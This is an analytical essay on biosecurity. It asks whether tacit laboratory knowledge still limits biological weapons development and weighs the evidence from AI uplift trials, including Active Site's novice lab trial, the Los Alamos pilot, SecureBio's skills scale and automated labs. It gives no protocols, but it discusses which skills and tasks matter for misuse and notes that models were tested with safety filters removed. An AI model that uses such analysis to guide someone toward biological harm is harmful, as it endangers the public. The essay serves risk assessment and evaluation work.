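People learn tacit skills by working together and talking freely about what went wrong, both of which a covert programme has to discourage. *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), a book review, describes how Soviet managers kept researchers apart, even within a single laboratory, while political overseers, some of them from the KGB, reported on their progress. Some scientists followed orders they knew would lead nowhere, and some falsified results. Success rates improved only when the government relaxed the rules to let scientists communicate more openly. The American programme had similar problems in its early years, when it was also highly secretive.

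Secrecy also affects hiring, because a covert programme needs people who will not talk. Iraq replaced competent scientists with loyal ones, and a dentist once ran one of the facilities in South Africa's programme.

If this is right, governments can set a programme back without catching it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, to include on-site inspections, partly because the prospect of an inspection has led programmes to stop work, move equipment and destroy documents. These interruptions are especially damaging when the material is alive and much of the knowledge exists only in a working team.

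The political scientist Jacques Hymans, another of the reviewers in the roundtable, wondered how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was so badly organised. He suggested that its size and disorder gave scientists some room to work out of Moscow's sight, whereas Iraqi scientists could not escape Saddam Hussein's scrutiny. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that some Soviet directors had overcome the system's faults, and that freedom does not guarantee good work. South Africa's programme had plenty of freedom, and its director used it to enrich himself.

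Hymans also complained that the book does not clearly define success, and this matters more for policy. An army wants a weapon that is predictable and spares its own troops. Someone who only wants to kill a lot of people needs neither, so it is not very reassuring that past programmes fell short of what armies wanted. Hymans pointed to an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet facility in 1979, which might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had been blowing towards the town. At the time, the programme did not yet have what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts as a finished anthrax weapon.

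She answered that the book does define a working weapon, in a footnote, as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and that an accident is not a weapon. This deals with the point about armies but leaves out cruder attacks, such as the one in Oregon in 1984, when followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh spread salmonella. She excludes them because they were aiming at local contamination. Her evidence is therefore much less informative about how hard it is to do harm on a small scale.

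It is also hard to tell how much the record reflects the difficulty of biology rather than bad management. The failures come from only a few programmes, and dictators or cult leaders ran some of them. Her interviewer worried that the next group might have a better manager. She replied that the need for secrecy leads any covert group to prefer loyalty to competence. That is plausible, but a handful of cases cannot show how strong the effect is.

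### How much better information can add

The earlier calculation had one factor for knowledge and one for physical work. Splitting the second in two helps to separate the claims in this argument. Let *K* (knowledge) be the chance of finding and understanding the written information, *A* (access) the chance of then getting the materials, equipment and space, and *E* (execution) the chance of then making the work succeed in practice. The chance of success is

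*P* = *K* × *A* × *E*.

The numbers in the table are invented, and *A* is 0.1 throughout.

| What changes | Chance before | Chance after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K* rises from 0.5 to 1; *E* stays at 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 2 times |
| *K* rises from 0.05 to 1; *E* stays at 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 20 times |
| *K* rises from 0.5 to 1; *E* rises from 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 6 times |

Information that affects only *K* cannot raise the chance of success above *A* × *E*, which is 0.01 in the first two rows, or multiply it by more than 1/*K*. Evidence that laboratory work is hard lowers the first limit but not the second. If *E* were 0.001 instead of 0.1, perfect knowledge would still double the chance of success in the first row and raise it twentyfold in the second.

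Anyone who says that better information would make little proportional difference has to show that would-be misusers already have most of the knowledge they need. The Soviet case cannot show this, because the plant started with the documents. How much people already know probably varies. A trained biologist may find and understand the relevant literature without help, while a novice may not know what to look for. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that an assessment should begin with what people already know. She agreed with her interviewer that a tool matters most for people who could succeed with it but not without it.

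The first two rows also assume that information does not affect execution. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley has good reasons for thinking this is mostly true. Step-by-step advice from an AI system is still explicit knowledge, and a user without experience cannot tell when it is wrong. Bad advice could even lower *E* by leading people to try approaches that don't work.

But Revill and Jefferson, who study the biological weapons regime, think that information and communications technology has already eroded some aspects of tacit knowledge. Olvera reports that even the most sceptical biosecurity experts interviewed for the essay expected AI-guided laboratory robots to make expertise easier to transfer eventually. Brent and McKelvey go further and dispute that tacit knowledge is such a barrier in the first place, and researchers have begun to test this in trials with real laboratory work. The question matters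 because modest help with execution can make more difference than perfect help with knowledge. In the third row, perfect knowledge contributes a factor of two and the improvement in execution a factor of three.

Estimating the factors separately can also mislead. Suppose that 10 people in a group of 100 could both get access and do the work, and the other 90 could do neither. The average is 0.1 for access and 0.1 for execution, and multiplying these suggests that 1 percent of the group could do both, when in fact 10 percent could. Skill, money and connections often go together, so a calculation based on the average person may badly underestimate the danger from the most capable people.

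Finally, the number of people who try matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. With the numbers in the first row, perfect knowledge raises the expected number of successes from 0.1 to 0.2 if 20 people try, and from 10 to 20 if 2,000 do. Past biological weapons programmes have been few, which favours the lower figure of 20, but we can infer little from them about how many people would try if the work seemed easier.

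Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wants officials to stress how difficult these weapons are, so that fewer people attempt them. Alexander Montgomery, another reviewer in the roundtable, asked whether it might be better to let such people waste their efforts on weapons that will not work. She disagreed, writing that biological weapons are "not unfeasible" and that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

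## The case that practical barriers are lower than they seem

Most of the evidence that tacit knowledge stops people from making weapons comes from a few twentieth-century programmes, the largest of which aimed to produce weapons for military use. Someone with a smaller aim, working today with AI, may need less skill and may have better ways of acquiring it. Several biosecurity researchers argue that both are true, and that governments and AI companies are relying on a barrier that may not hold.

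### Putting tacit knowledge into words

Brent and McKelvey most directly challenge the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their RAND paper, points out that by their definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey divide what a project needs into separate capabilities, which they call "elements of success", and argue that a language model can describe these in words. If they are right, what seems to be a single barrier is a set of capabilities that a model might teach.

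Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no real scientific training but learned difficult chemistry from the internet. They consider that work more complex than common bench techniques in biology. Breivik wrote in his notes that written instructions were not enough, and that he had to choose between alternatives and work out why things went wrong.

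Breivik needed skills that were not in the text, as sceptics would expect, but he acquired them without the hands-on mentorship that Olvera considers essential in biology. Chemistry may be a poor guide to biology, though, because chemicals don't die and are much less vulnerable to stray microbes. We can also infer little from one success about how many people tried something similar and failed. And since Breivik managed without a chatbot, his case is evidence about what a determined amateur can learn but doesn't show how much AI adds.

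Brent and McKelvey examined what AI adds by holding long dialogues with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked for help with a known laboratory task in virology and judged that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance. They concluded that such models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. All three models are now well behind the best ones, and Llama 3.1 is open-weight, so nobody can withdraw it.

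The dialogues show what the models could describe, as judged by two people who knew what a good answer looked like, but not what a beginner would have done with the answers. Romero-Severson and colleagues think the gap between describing such work and doing it is large, especially for people without expertise.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's two replies in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is that analysts like Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge too narrowly. This is partly a dispute about a word. No chatbot can supply tacit knowledge if the term means knowledge that is impossible to express, but a good enough chatbot might supply all of it if the term means whatever nobody has written down yet. Neither definition settles how much of each kind a particular project needs. The sapphire measurements, for example, needed both kinds.

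Her other reply is that users without experience cannot tell whether a model's advice is right. How much this matters depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a project needs *n* pieces of advice, a share *e* of all advice is wrong, and the user catches a share *c* of the mistakes. The chance of getting through without acting on a mistake is then

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))ⁿ.

In an invented example, a user follows 20 pieces of advice, of which 10 percent are wrong on average. A novice who catches no mistakes has about a 12 percent chance of avoiding every error, while an experienced user who catches half of them has about a 36 percent chance. If only 1 percent of the advice is wrong, the chances are about 82 and 90 percent. The experienced user's chance falls from about three times the novice's to about 1.1 times.

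AI advice seems to be improving. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models from mid-2025 made serious mistakes when advising novices in a laboratory trial, and that models from 2026 no longer make them. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study in which models were better at troubleshooting virology procedures than 94 percent of the experts tested. However, that was a written test with the problems already described, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice a problem and describe it properly before a model can help.

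The objection about judging advice was a good one for the models of 2025, but it weakens as models become more reliable. The objection about practical skill does not depend on reliability, because even perfect instructions do not give people the muscle memory and sense memory that Olvera considers critical to delicate procedures.

### How much skill is enough

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio accepts that some laboratory skills take years to learn, but doubts that someone intent on misuse needs them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four SecureBio colleagues place skills on a scale from routine execution to expert judgement. The table gives their estimates of how long each takes to learn.

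| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a whole procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment, scale or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues argue that calling all these skills "tacit knowledge" makes the barrier look higher than it is. Some bodily skills are hard to describe but quick to learn, and some expert judgement is very hard to acquire but isn't needed for a dangerous result. They contend that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, the literature on tacit knowledge could be accurate about weapons programmes and still offer little reassurance.

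Many people have the foundational skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, a rate of over a million every eight years. Each year some 7,500 students take part in iGEM, an international competition to engineer biological systems. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Jia and colleagues say this is because training resources are easy to find, people can become competent within weeks, and many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

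Most of the people in these figures learned from teachers in working laboratories, which a covert group may not have. This seems a modest obstacle for the easiest tasks, because work that takes days with supervision takes weeks without it. A bigger problem is that the figures cover harmless work, so they show that basic skills are common but not that they are enough.

Readers have to rely heavily on the authors' judgement for that claim, though the authors have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them to draw on. They could hardly prove it in public, because demonstrating which path is simplest would create the kind of attention hazard that Bostrom described. Sceptics face the same problem, since listing every difficulty in detail would show people what to prepare for.

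Both sides accept that adapting a written procedure is hard, and Jia and colleagues put this skill near the difficult end of their scale. The two sides disagree about whether the simplest dangerous project needs much adaptation. Industrial production at Stepnogorsk certainly did, but changes of scale are one reason adaptation is needed. A small project that tolerates mistakes might need far less.

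Sceptics can also answer that making a dangerous microbe is only an early stage in building a weapon. As Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts it, a biological agent (the microbe or toxin itself) "is not a weapon". This is a strong reply to anyone who treats success in the laboratory as the end of the project, but it is weaker where the aim is local harm, as in the Oregon salmonella attack, or where the disease is contagious.

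### Whether help matters more to people with some training

Public debate usually concerns complete novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Experts in a neighbouring field may use it to fill gaps in their knowledge. Specialists already have the basic competence, so they probably gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

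The middle group, people who can do routine laboratory work but do not know a particular subject, is likely to gain most from better knowledge. Success takes knowledge, access and execution together, so better knowledge does little for someone who cannot do the practical work or who already knows nearly everything relevant.

Two past cases partly support this. Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a senior researcher at an American military biodefence institute sent the anthrax letters of 2001. But Aum's biological programme failed, and even the virologists at Vector were slow to learn weapons work, so training in a related subject may help less than it seems to.

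The risk of a successful attack depends on how many people try as well as how able they are, and there are far more novices than trained people. The table below uses invented figures for a country where one person in a million would attempt an attack, regardless of training. "Expected successes" is the number of people who would try multiplied by each person's chance of success.

| Group | Would try | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Added expected successes |
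|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million untrained people | 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.018 |
| 2 million biology graduates | 2 | 1 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 0.08 |
| 20,000 specialists | 0.02 | 20 in 100 | 30 in 100 | 0.002 |

Untrained people have the largest proportional gain, a factor of ten, but graduates account for most of the added danger. If AI instead raised an untrained person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the untrained group would add about 0.2 expected successes, more than twice as many as the graduates. So trained people can account for more of the added danger with one generation of models but not with a later one. The table also assumes everyone works alone, but an untrained group could recruit a graduate.

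As a model gradually improves at biology, it will probably help people who can question and correct it before it helps people who cannot. A company that tests only complete novices could therefore miss an early warning, finding no effect while its model is already helping graduates past specific obstacles. Experts are harder to test because they differ so much from one another, but a researcher could give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare the results.

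The sceptics' objection about judging advice is weakest for experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI tools may help experts diagnose and fix problems. She adds that they would still have to check the solutions in the laboratory, which is a weaker claim than saying that AI makes little difference.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly make existing experts more efficient or enable people with little prior knowledge. The line between the two groups may also be shifting. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI did better than expert baselines on several computer-based tasks, though this does not establish whether they would also do better in laboratory work.

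### Whether automation shrinks the footprint

If practical skill is the remaining barrier, machines might remove it. Laboratories have used robots for years, but experts usually had to set up the instruments and fix the procedure in advance. Users of AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describe an experiment in ordinary language, and AI agents (models that plan and carry out a series of actions with software or equipment) turn the request into instructions for the instruments.

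*Nature* published the team's results on 4 November 2026. According to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a report for *China Science Daily*, different AI agents search the literature, choose materials, design the procedure, write code, operate the hardware and analyse the results, then revise the plan. Each instrument has a description of what it can do and how to use it. The longest demonstration stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly, which took 11,382 hardware operations.

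The experiments still required much human work. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked the chemical supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments involved only DNA and related molecules, not living cells or animals, so they avoided many of the difficulties that make biology slow.

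AutoDNA shows that a person requesting an experiment may not need to know how to perform it. It does not show that a novice could use the system for dangerous work, and Turner points out that the paper did not measure how much help a novice would get. The people who built and maintain the laboratory still supply the skill. To benefit, an outsider would need to gain access to such a laboratory or build one, and building one takes far more expertise than doing the experiments by hand.

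Automation therefore seems to shift the need for space, equipment and practice from the user to the facility more than it reduces that need. This could make misuse easier to prevent, because a few expensive facilities are easier to monitor than thousands of ordinary benches, provided that they check what customers ask for. But automation also removes people who might notice something wrong. Julius Lucks, a synthetic biologist whom Turner quotes, worried that once such an operation is running, "you're not in the loop". Haibo Chen, who helped to create AutoDNA, responded that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety and security plan, including explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause experiments.

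OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), a study with the start-up Red Queen Bio, tested whether GPT-5 could improve a routine, harmless procedure for copying pieces of DNA. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model used these to propose more. Work on the main part of the procedure took five rounds and 44 variations. The best version, which also included a separate set of changes to another part, was 79 times as efficient as the original.

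On SecureBio's scale, improving a procedure is much closer to difficult than to routine, so this is good evidence that a model can supply some of what takes people months or years to learn. The scientists did not steer the model, apart from answering its questions. But they did all the laboratory work in the main experiment, and their skill made the results reliable enough to learn from. Even so, many of the best early results shrank when they repeated the tests, and OpenAI notes that the improvements are specific to this set-up. The experiment therefore shows something about how a model performs with trained people, but provides almost no evidence about how it would perform with a beginner.

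The project also included a robot that took instructions in plain English. Scientists and the robot each compared an improved version of the procedure with the standard one. The improvement was 2.39-fold for the scientists and 2.13-fold for the robot, but the robot produced about a tenth as many bacterial colonies. OpenAI suggests that the robot needs to get better at handling liquids, controlling temperature and reproducing the finer points of how people handle cells. Those finer points sound a lot like tacit knowledge, although an engineer might eventually build them into the machine.

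A later collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used an automated laboratory on a much larger scale. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40 percent compared with an earlier benchmark. This suggests that automation has made repeated attempts much easier but has not yet removed the need for them. That would be a real change for anyone with access to the laboratory, but anyone without it would still have to make every attempt by hand.

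Fast experiments can also produce wrong answers. A 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory, had made dozens of new substances within days. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the paper later needed a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the substances were new and whether the data supported the claims. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) describes a persistent "reality gap" in automated biology, where failures go unnoticed, samples get mixed up or contaminated, and conditions drift over time. An experienced biologist might suspect such a problem from an odd result. An untrained user would be more likely to accept the result, which is the same objection sceptics raise about bad advice.

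These are limits of current systems, and some may not last long. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged that people remain essential for overseeing and carrying out the work, but that partial automation may still spread skills whose scarcity has historically held back weapons development. That seems about right for the near future. A robot that replaces only some skilled people could still reduce the number of specialists a group has to recruit and trust.

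### AI agents that run design software

Some biological work is done entirely on a computer and requires no laboratory skill. Researchers use specialised software to predict how molecules will behave or to design new ones. This software often requires expertise of its own, but an AI agent could operate it for someone who lacks that expertise.

In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven AI agents could choose and operate biological software tools. The agents managed the initial interactions, which the researchers think "could lower expertise barriers" for people who want to use the tools. The study does not establish that the agents could design anything that works, and the researchers recommend testing that ability separately.

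Other AI agents have taken on more of the research process. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built ‘scientists’ get the job* describes the Virtual Lab, in which a human researcher proposes a question and one AI agent directs a team of others, each with a different scientific speciality. The agents discuss the problem and run virtual experiments. People can then check the results in a real laboratory. They do less than in an ordinary project, but they still have to choose a sensible question and find out whether the answer is true, which are probably the steps where experience matters most.

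The risk also depends on the software. A July 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes tools that contribute materially to biological design, engineering or experimental planning from many defensive and analytic tools, such as those for harmless classification or quality control. An AI agent that lets a novice run tools of the second kind may spread expertise widely without adding much risk.

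Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply about weapons applies strongly here because it covers biological agents "whether designed by humans or by AI". A digital design is even further from a weapon than a cultured microbe is. Better design software could still save a skilled group time by giving it fewer bad candidates to make and test. A novice with the same design would still need somebody to make it and, if it failed, might not be able to tell whether the cause was a bad design or a lab mistake.

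## What trials of AI help in biology have measured

The first controlled studies of AI and biological weapons assessed written plans. In a RAND study from January 2024, teams posing as attackers drew up plans, some with a language model and the internet and others with the internet alone. Expert judges found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. The same month, OpenAI published a similar test of GPT-4 with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the model raised the biologists' average score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was large enough to rule out chance.

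These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. Later written tests were less reassuring. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that Anthropic's 2025 trials with novices found notable uplift on acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. But these trials still tested planning, and very few trials have been run in a real laboratory.

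### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial, which the research nonprofit Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a set of biological tasks. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

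The participants were novices at laboratory work, but about four in five were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they were not representative of the public. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the random assignment, so that both groups started out equally familiar with them.

Three of the five tasks formed the "core" sequence, which stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. These tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself. Participants received goals without instructions and worked without human help for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

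The researchers chose their main measure in advance: how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people with the internet alone did so, as did four of the 77 with AI. The table combines that result with the success rates for single tasks from Active Site's summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet alone | Internet plus AI |
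|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider, at 80 percent with AI against 63 percent without, and the corresponding probability was 2.5 percent. But the researchers made several comparisons, so one result at this level could still be luck. People with AI also finished the cell culture task about six days sooner on average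 and needed fewer attempts.

The internet group's result on the same task may matter more to the debate about tacit knowledge. Students usually learn to keep cells alive by working beside someone experienced, so the researchers had expected novices to find it difficult. Yet more than half of the people with no teacher and no AI managed it within eight weeks. This supports the view of Jia and colleagues at SecureBio that people can pick up some hands-on skills quickly. It doesn't show that every such skill is easy, and more than 90 percent of participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence.

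Active Site also gave participants a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, which a covert group would have to get for itself. Participants had to work out what to request from a list that included irrelevant items, but they did not have to buy anything, set up a laboratory or hide their work. In the earlier formula, *P* = *K* × *A* × *E*, the trial set access (*A*) to 1 for everyone and measured knowledge and execution together.

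The success rates are therefore probably higher than the same people would achieve in eight weeks on their own. The ratio of the two groups' success rates is more useful because, if AI has no effect on access, *A* cancels out and the ratio is the same outside the laboratory as inside it. But if AI also helps people find suppliers or set up a workspace, the trial could not have detected that help.

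Hong and colleagues list other limits. They split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of it, particularly the DNA assembly, so they warn against concluding that the successful participants could have set up a laboratory or carried out a whole project. But eight weeks is not long, and someone with a year to spare might get much further.

### How large an effect the trial could have missed

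The main result was a success rate of 5.2 percent with AI and 6.6 percent without it. So few people succeeded that this difference is almost no evidence that AI made people worse. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its rate would have been 7.8 percent, higher than the other group's.

For the core sequence, the success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it. The 95 percent confidence interval, which is the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. If the true rate without AI was 6.6 percent, the true rate with AI could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 17 percent.

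The researchers assumed that about 19 percent of people would complete the core sequence without AI and 40 percent with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect a gap of that size. Given how few succeeded, they later calculated that a trial like theirs would have only a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard rule of thumb, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

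Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For a task that 10 percent of novices can do without AI, this means that between 7 and 26 percent could do it with AI, most likely about 14 percent. They estimated an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all.

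This estimate deserves more weight than the headline result because it uses much more of the data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It also depends on the tasks having enough in common for success at one to be evidence of AI's effect on another. Several versions of the statistical model gave similar overall estimates, which makes the finding somewhat more credible.

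The upper limit is probably the most useful number for policy. If the model is about right, AI systems from mid-2025 were very unlikely to make an average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed at tasks like these. That does not rule out much larger gains for particular people. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, the researchers found no group that benefited more than others, such as people with more biology experience.

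The trial has so far shown no sign that modest gains on single tasks multiply into a large gain over a long project. The model's estimate of the gain for completing all three core tasks was 1.32-fold, slightly lower than for a typical single task. Three independent tasks with a 1.42-fold gain on each would give a gain of nearly threefold. One reason for the difference may be that the tasks overlapped. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the success rate for virus production already includes any help that AI gave with cell culture.

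There is stronger evidence that AI helped people get part of the way. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group. These results are weaker evidence than 22 independent ones would be, because someone who gets far in a task is counted at every step along the way. In a model that allowed for this, the probability that people with AI got further was between 81 and 96 percent, depending on the task. People who got further in the eight weeks of the trial would presumably have been more likely to finish if given another eight, but the trial did not test this.

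### Where participants went wrong

Some people took the results as confirmation that tacit knowledge is a serious barrier, while others thought the models had not been good enough. Few people would finish under either explanation, so the success rates could not show which was right.

Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on the DNA assembly task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before the hands-on work, participants had to choose what to use and how to use it, and they could make both choices entirely on a computer. The team expected language models to be especially helpful with these choices.

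The notebooks showed that only 29 of the 77 people with AI had made both choices correctly by their last attempt. The original analysis had suggested that these choices went well, because 60 people requested materials and the trial's records counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people then succeeded, so most of the 56 appeared to have failed at the bench. But many of them had requested several items, of which only some were right, and had then used the wrong ones.

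The 65 failures therefore divide as follows:

| What happened to people with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Made at least one wrong choice before the hands-on step | 31 |
| Made the right choices, then failed at the hands-on step | 17 |

Of the 29 people who had a chance of success at the hands-on step, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent. On the original count, it was 12 out of 56, or 21 percent. A lack of manual skill may explain the 17 failures in this group, but it cannot fully explain the failures of the 31 people who were working from a wrong choice, though some of them might have failed even with the right one. The 29 may also have been more careful or more able than the rest, in which case 41 percent would be too optimistic for the others.

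In the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice. They did not cause every wrong choice, since a person can ignore good advice or ask a confusing question. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

As a rough calculation, suppose better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to the right choices, and 41 percent of them had then succeeded. About 25 people, or 32 percent of the group, would have completed the task, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. This is close to the best case because it assumes the other 31 were as capable as the 29. The calculation covers only one of the three tasks, but it suggests that better advice could turn a result showing no benefit into one showing a noticeable benefit, without any change in people's manual skill.

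Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that badly written questions threw off the older models much more easily, which is a particular problem for novices. They concluded that a trial with newer models might find greater uplift, which seems likely for this task. However, testing new models on old questions can't replace a new trial, because people may misunderstand better advice in new ways.

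Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants who had AI became less inclined to say that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people learn some laboratory skills best by watching. Using AI more did not make participants more likely to succeed at cell culture. The models could interpret images, but 40 percent of the AI group never showed one a picture of their work.

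### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already run a similar but very small experiment. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT o1, an OpenAI model that was already old when the results appeared in December 2025. The task was a common, harmless three-day procedure, and all the supplies were provided.

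On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which had no AI. One more person in each group succeeded on a second attempt, bringing the totals to four and two. The paper gives the internet group's final figure as three of five, which does not match its counts. With only ten people, even the first result is weak evidence. If AI made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed, chance would put three or more of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time.

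The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to word another question to the model. They wanted everyone to get as far as possible through the task, which was sensible in a pilot, but it makes the success rates hard to interpret because a person working alone would not have had this help.

The study's observations are more informative than its numbers, and they include difficulties that a score on a written test would not reveal. In an early version, volunteers used a model that could talk and watch video, but they found this distracting and mostly went back to reading text. The model also kept telling people to press a red button on machines that did not have one. The o1 model did not seem to do this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

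Romero-Severson and colleagues think future studies should not aim for statistical significance, because people vary too much and laboratory success is too hard to measure. They would rather see researchers observe a few people closely to learn how AI helps or hinders them. But Active Site wants to keep repeating large trials so that the results are comparable over time. The reanalysis of Active Site's trial is a good argument for doing both. Random assignment made the comparison between the groups fair, but researchers had to read notebooks closely to find out why so many people had failed.

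Both trials also had trouble choosing a task of the right difficulty. The Los Alamos researchers thought their task was too easy, because people without AI mostly managed it, at least with some help, which left little room for AI to improve the results. Active Site's core sequence was too hard, and hardly anyone finished it. The cell culture task in the same trial fell between these extremes and produced the trial's clearest sign of an effect.

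### Tasks on a computer

AI has made a much larger proportional difference when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere gave 57 novices eight sets of difficult biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Some could use only the internet, while others could also consult several leading models and compare their answers. They had up to 13 hours for the most involved problems.

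Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gain the researchers highlight on any single set of problems was also about fourfold, on a test of knowledge about human pathogens. The lower end of the overall interval matches the upper end of Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task.

The study also compared novices to experts who had only the internet. The novices with AI did better on three of the four problem sets with an expert score. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had ample time. Still, most people would not expect someone with a background in philosophy or English to beat a specialist at biology just by taking longer.

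The researchers acknowledge several weaknesses. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried. A few people found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to one set early. The study probably understated the gain from AI, because it gave every participant the key published paper for the virology design problem, while the models had to find the relevant literature themselves.

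A ratio can also make a modest gain sound dramatic. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical newsletter article, points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent without AI to about 17 percent with it. Novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong, although the problems were hard enough that experts often did too.

On these figures, the uplift (*p*₁ − *p*₀) was about 12 percentage points, compared with 13.5 points for cell culture in Active Site's trial. The two gains are therefore about the same size as differences, although the ratio was much larger in the computer-based study (fourfold) than in cell culture (1.25-fold). Because 55 percent of people succeeded in cell culture without AI, the ratio there could not have exceeded about 1.8, even if everyone with AI had succeeded. The gap between the two ratios partly reflects how hard the tasks were without AI.

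This explains only part of the gap, because success on the core sequence had plenty of room to rise but did not. Newer models can't explain it either, since both studies used systems from about the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

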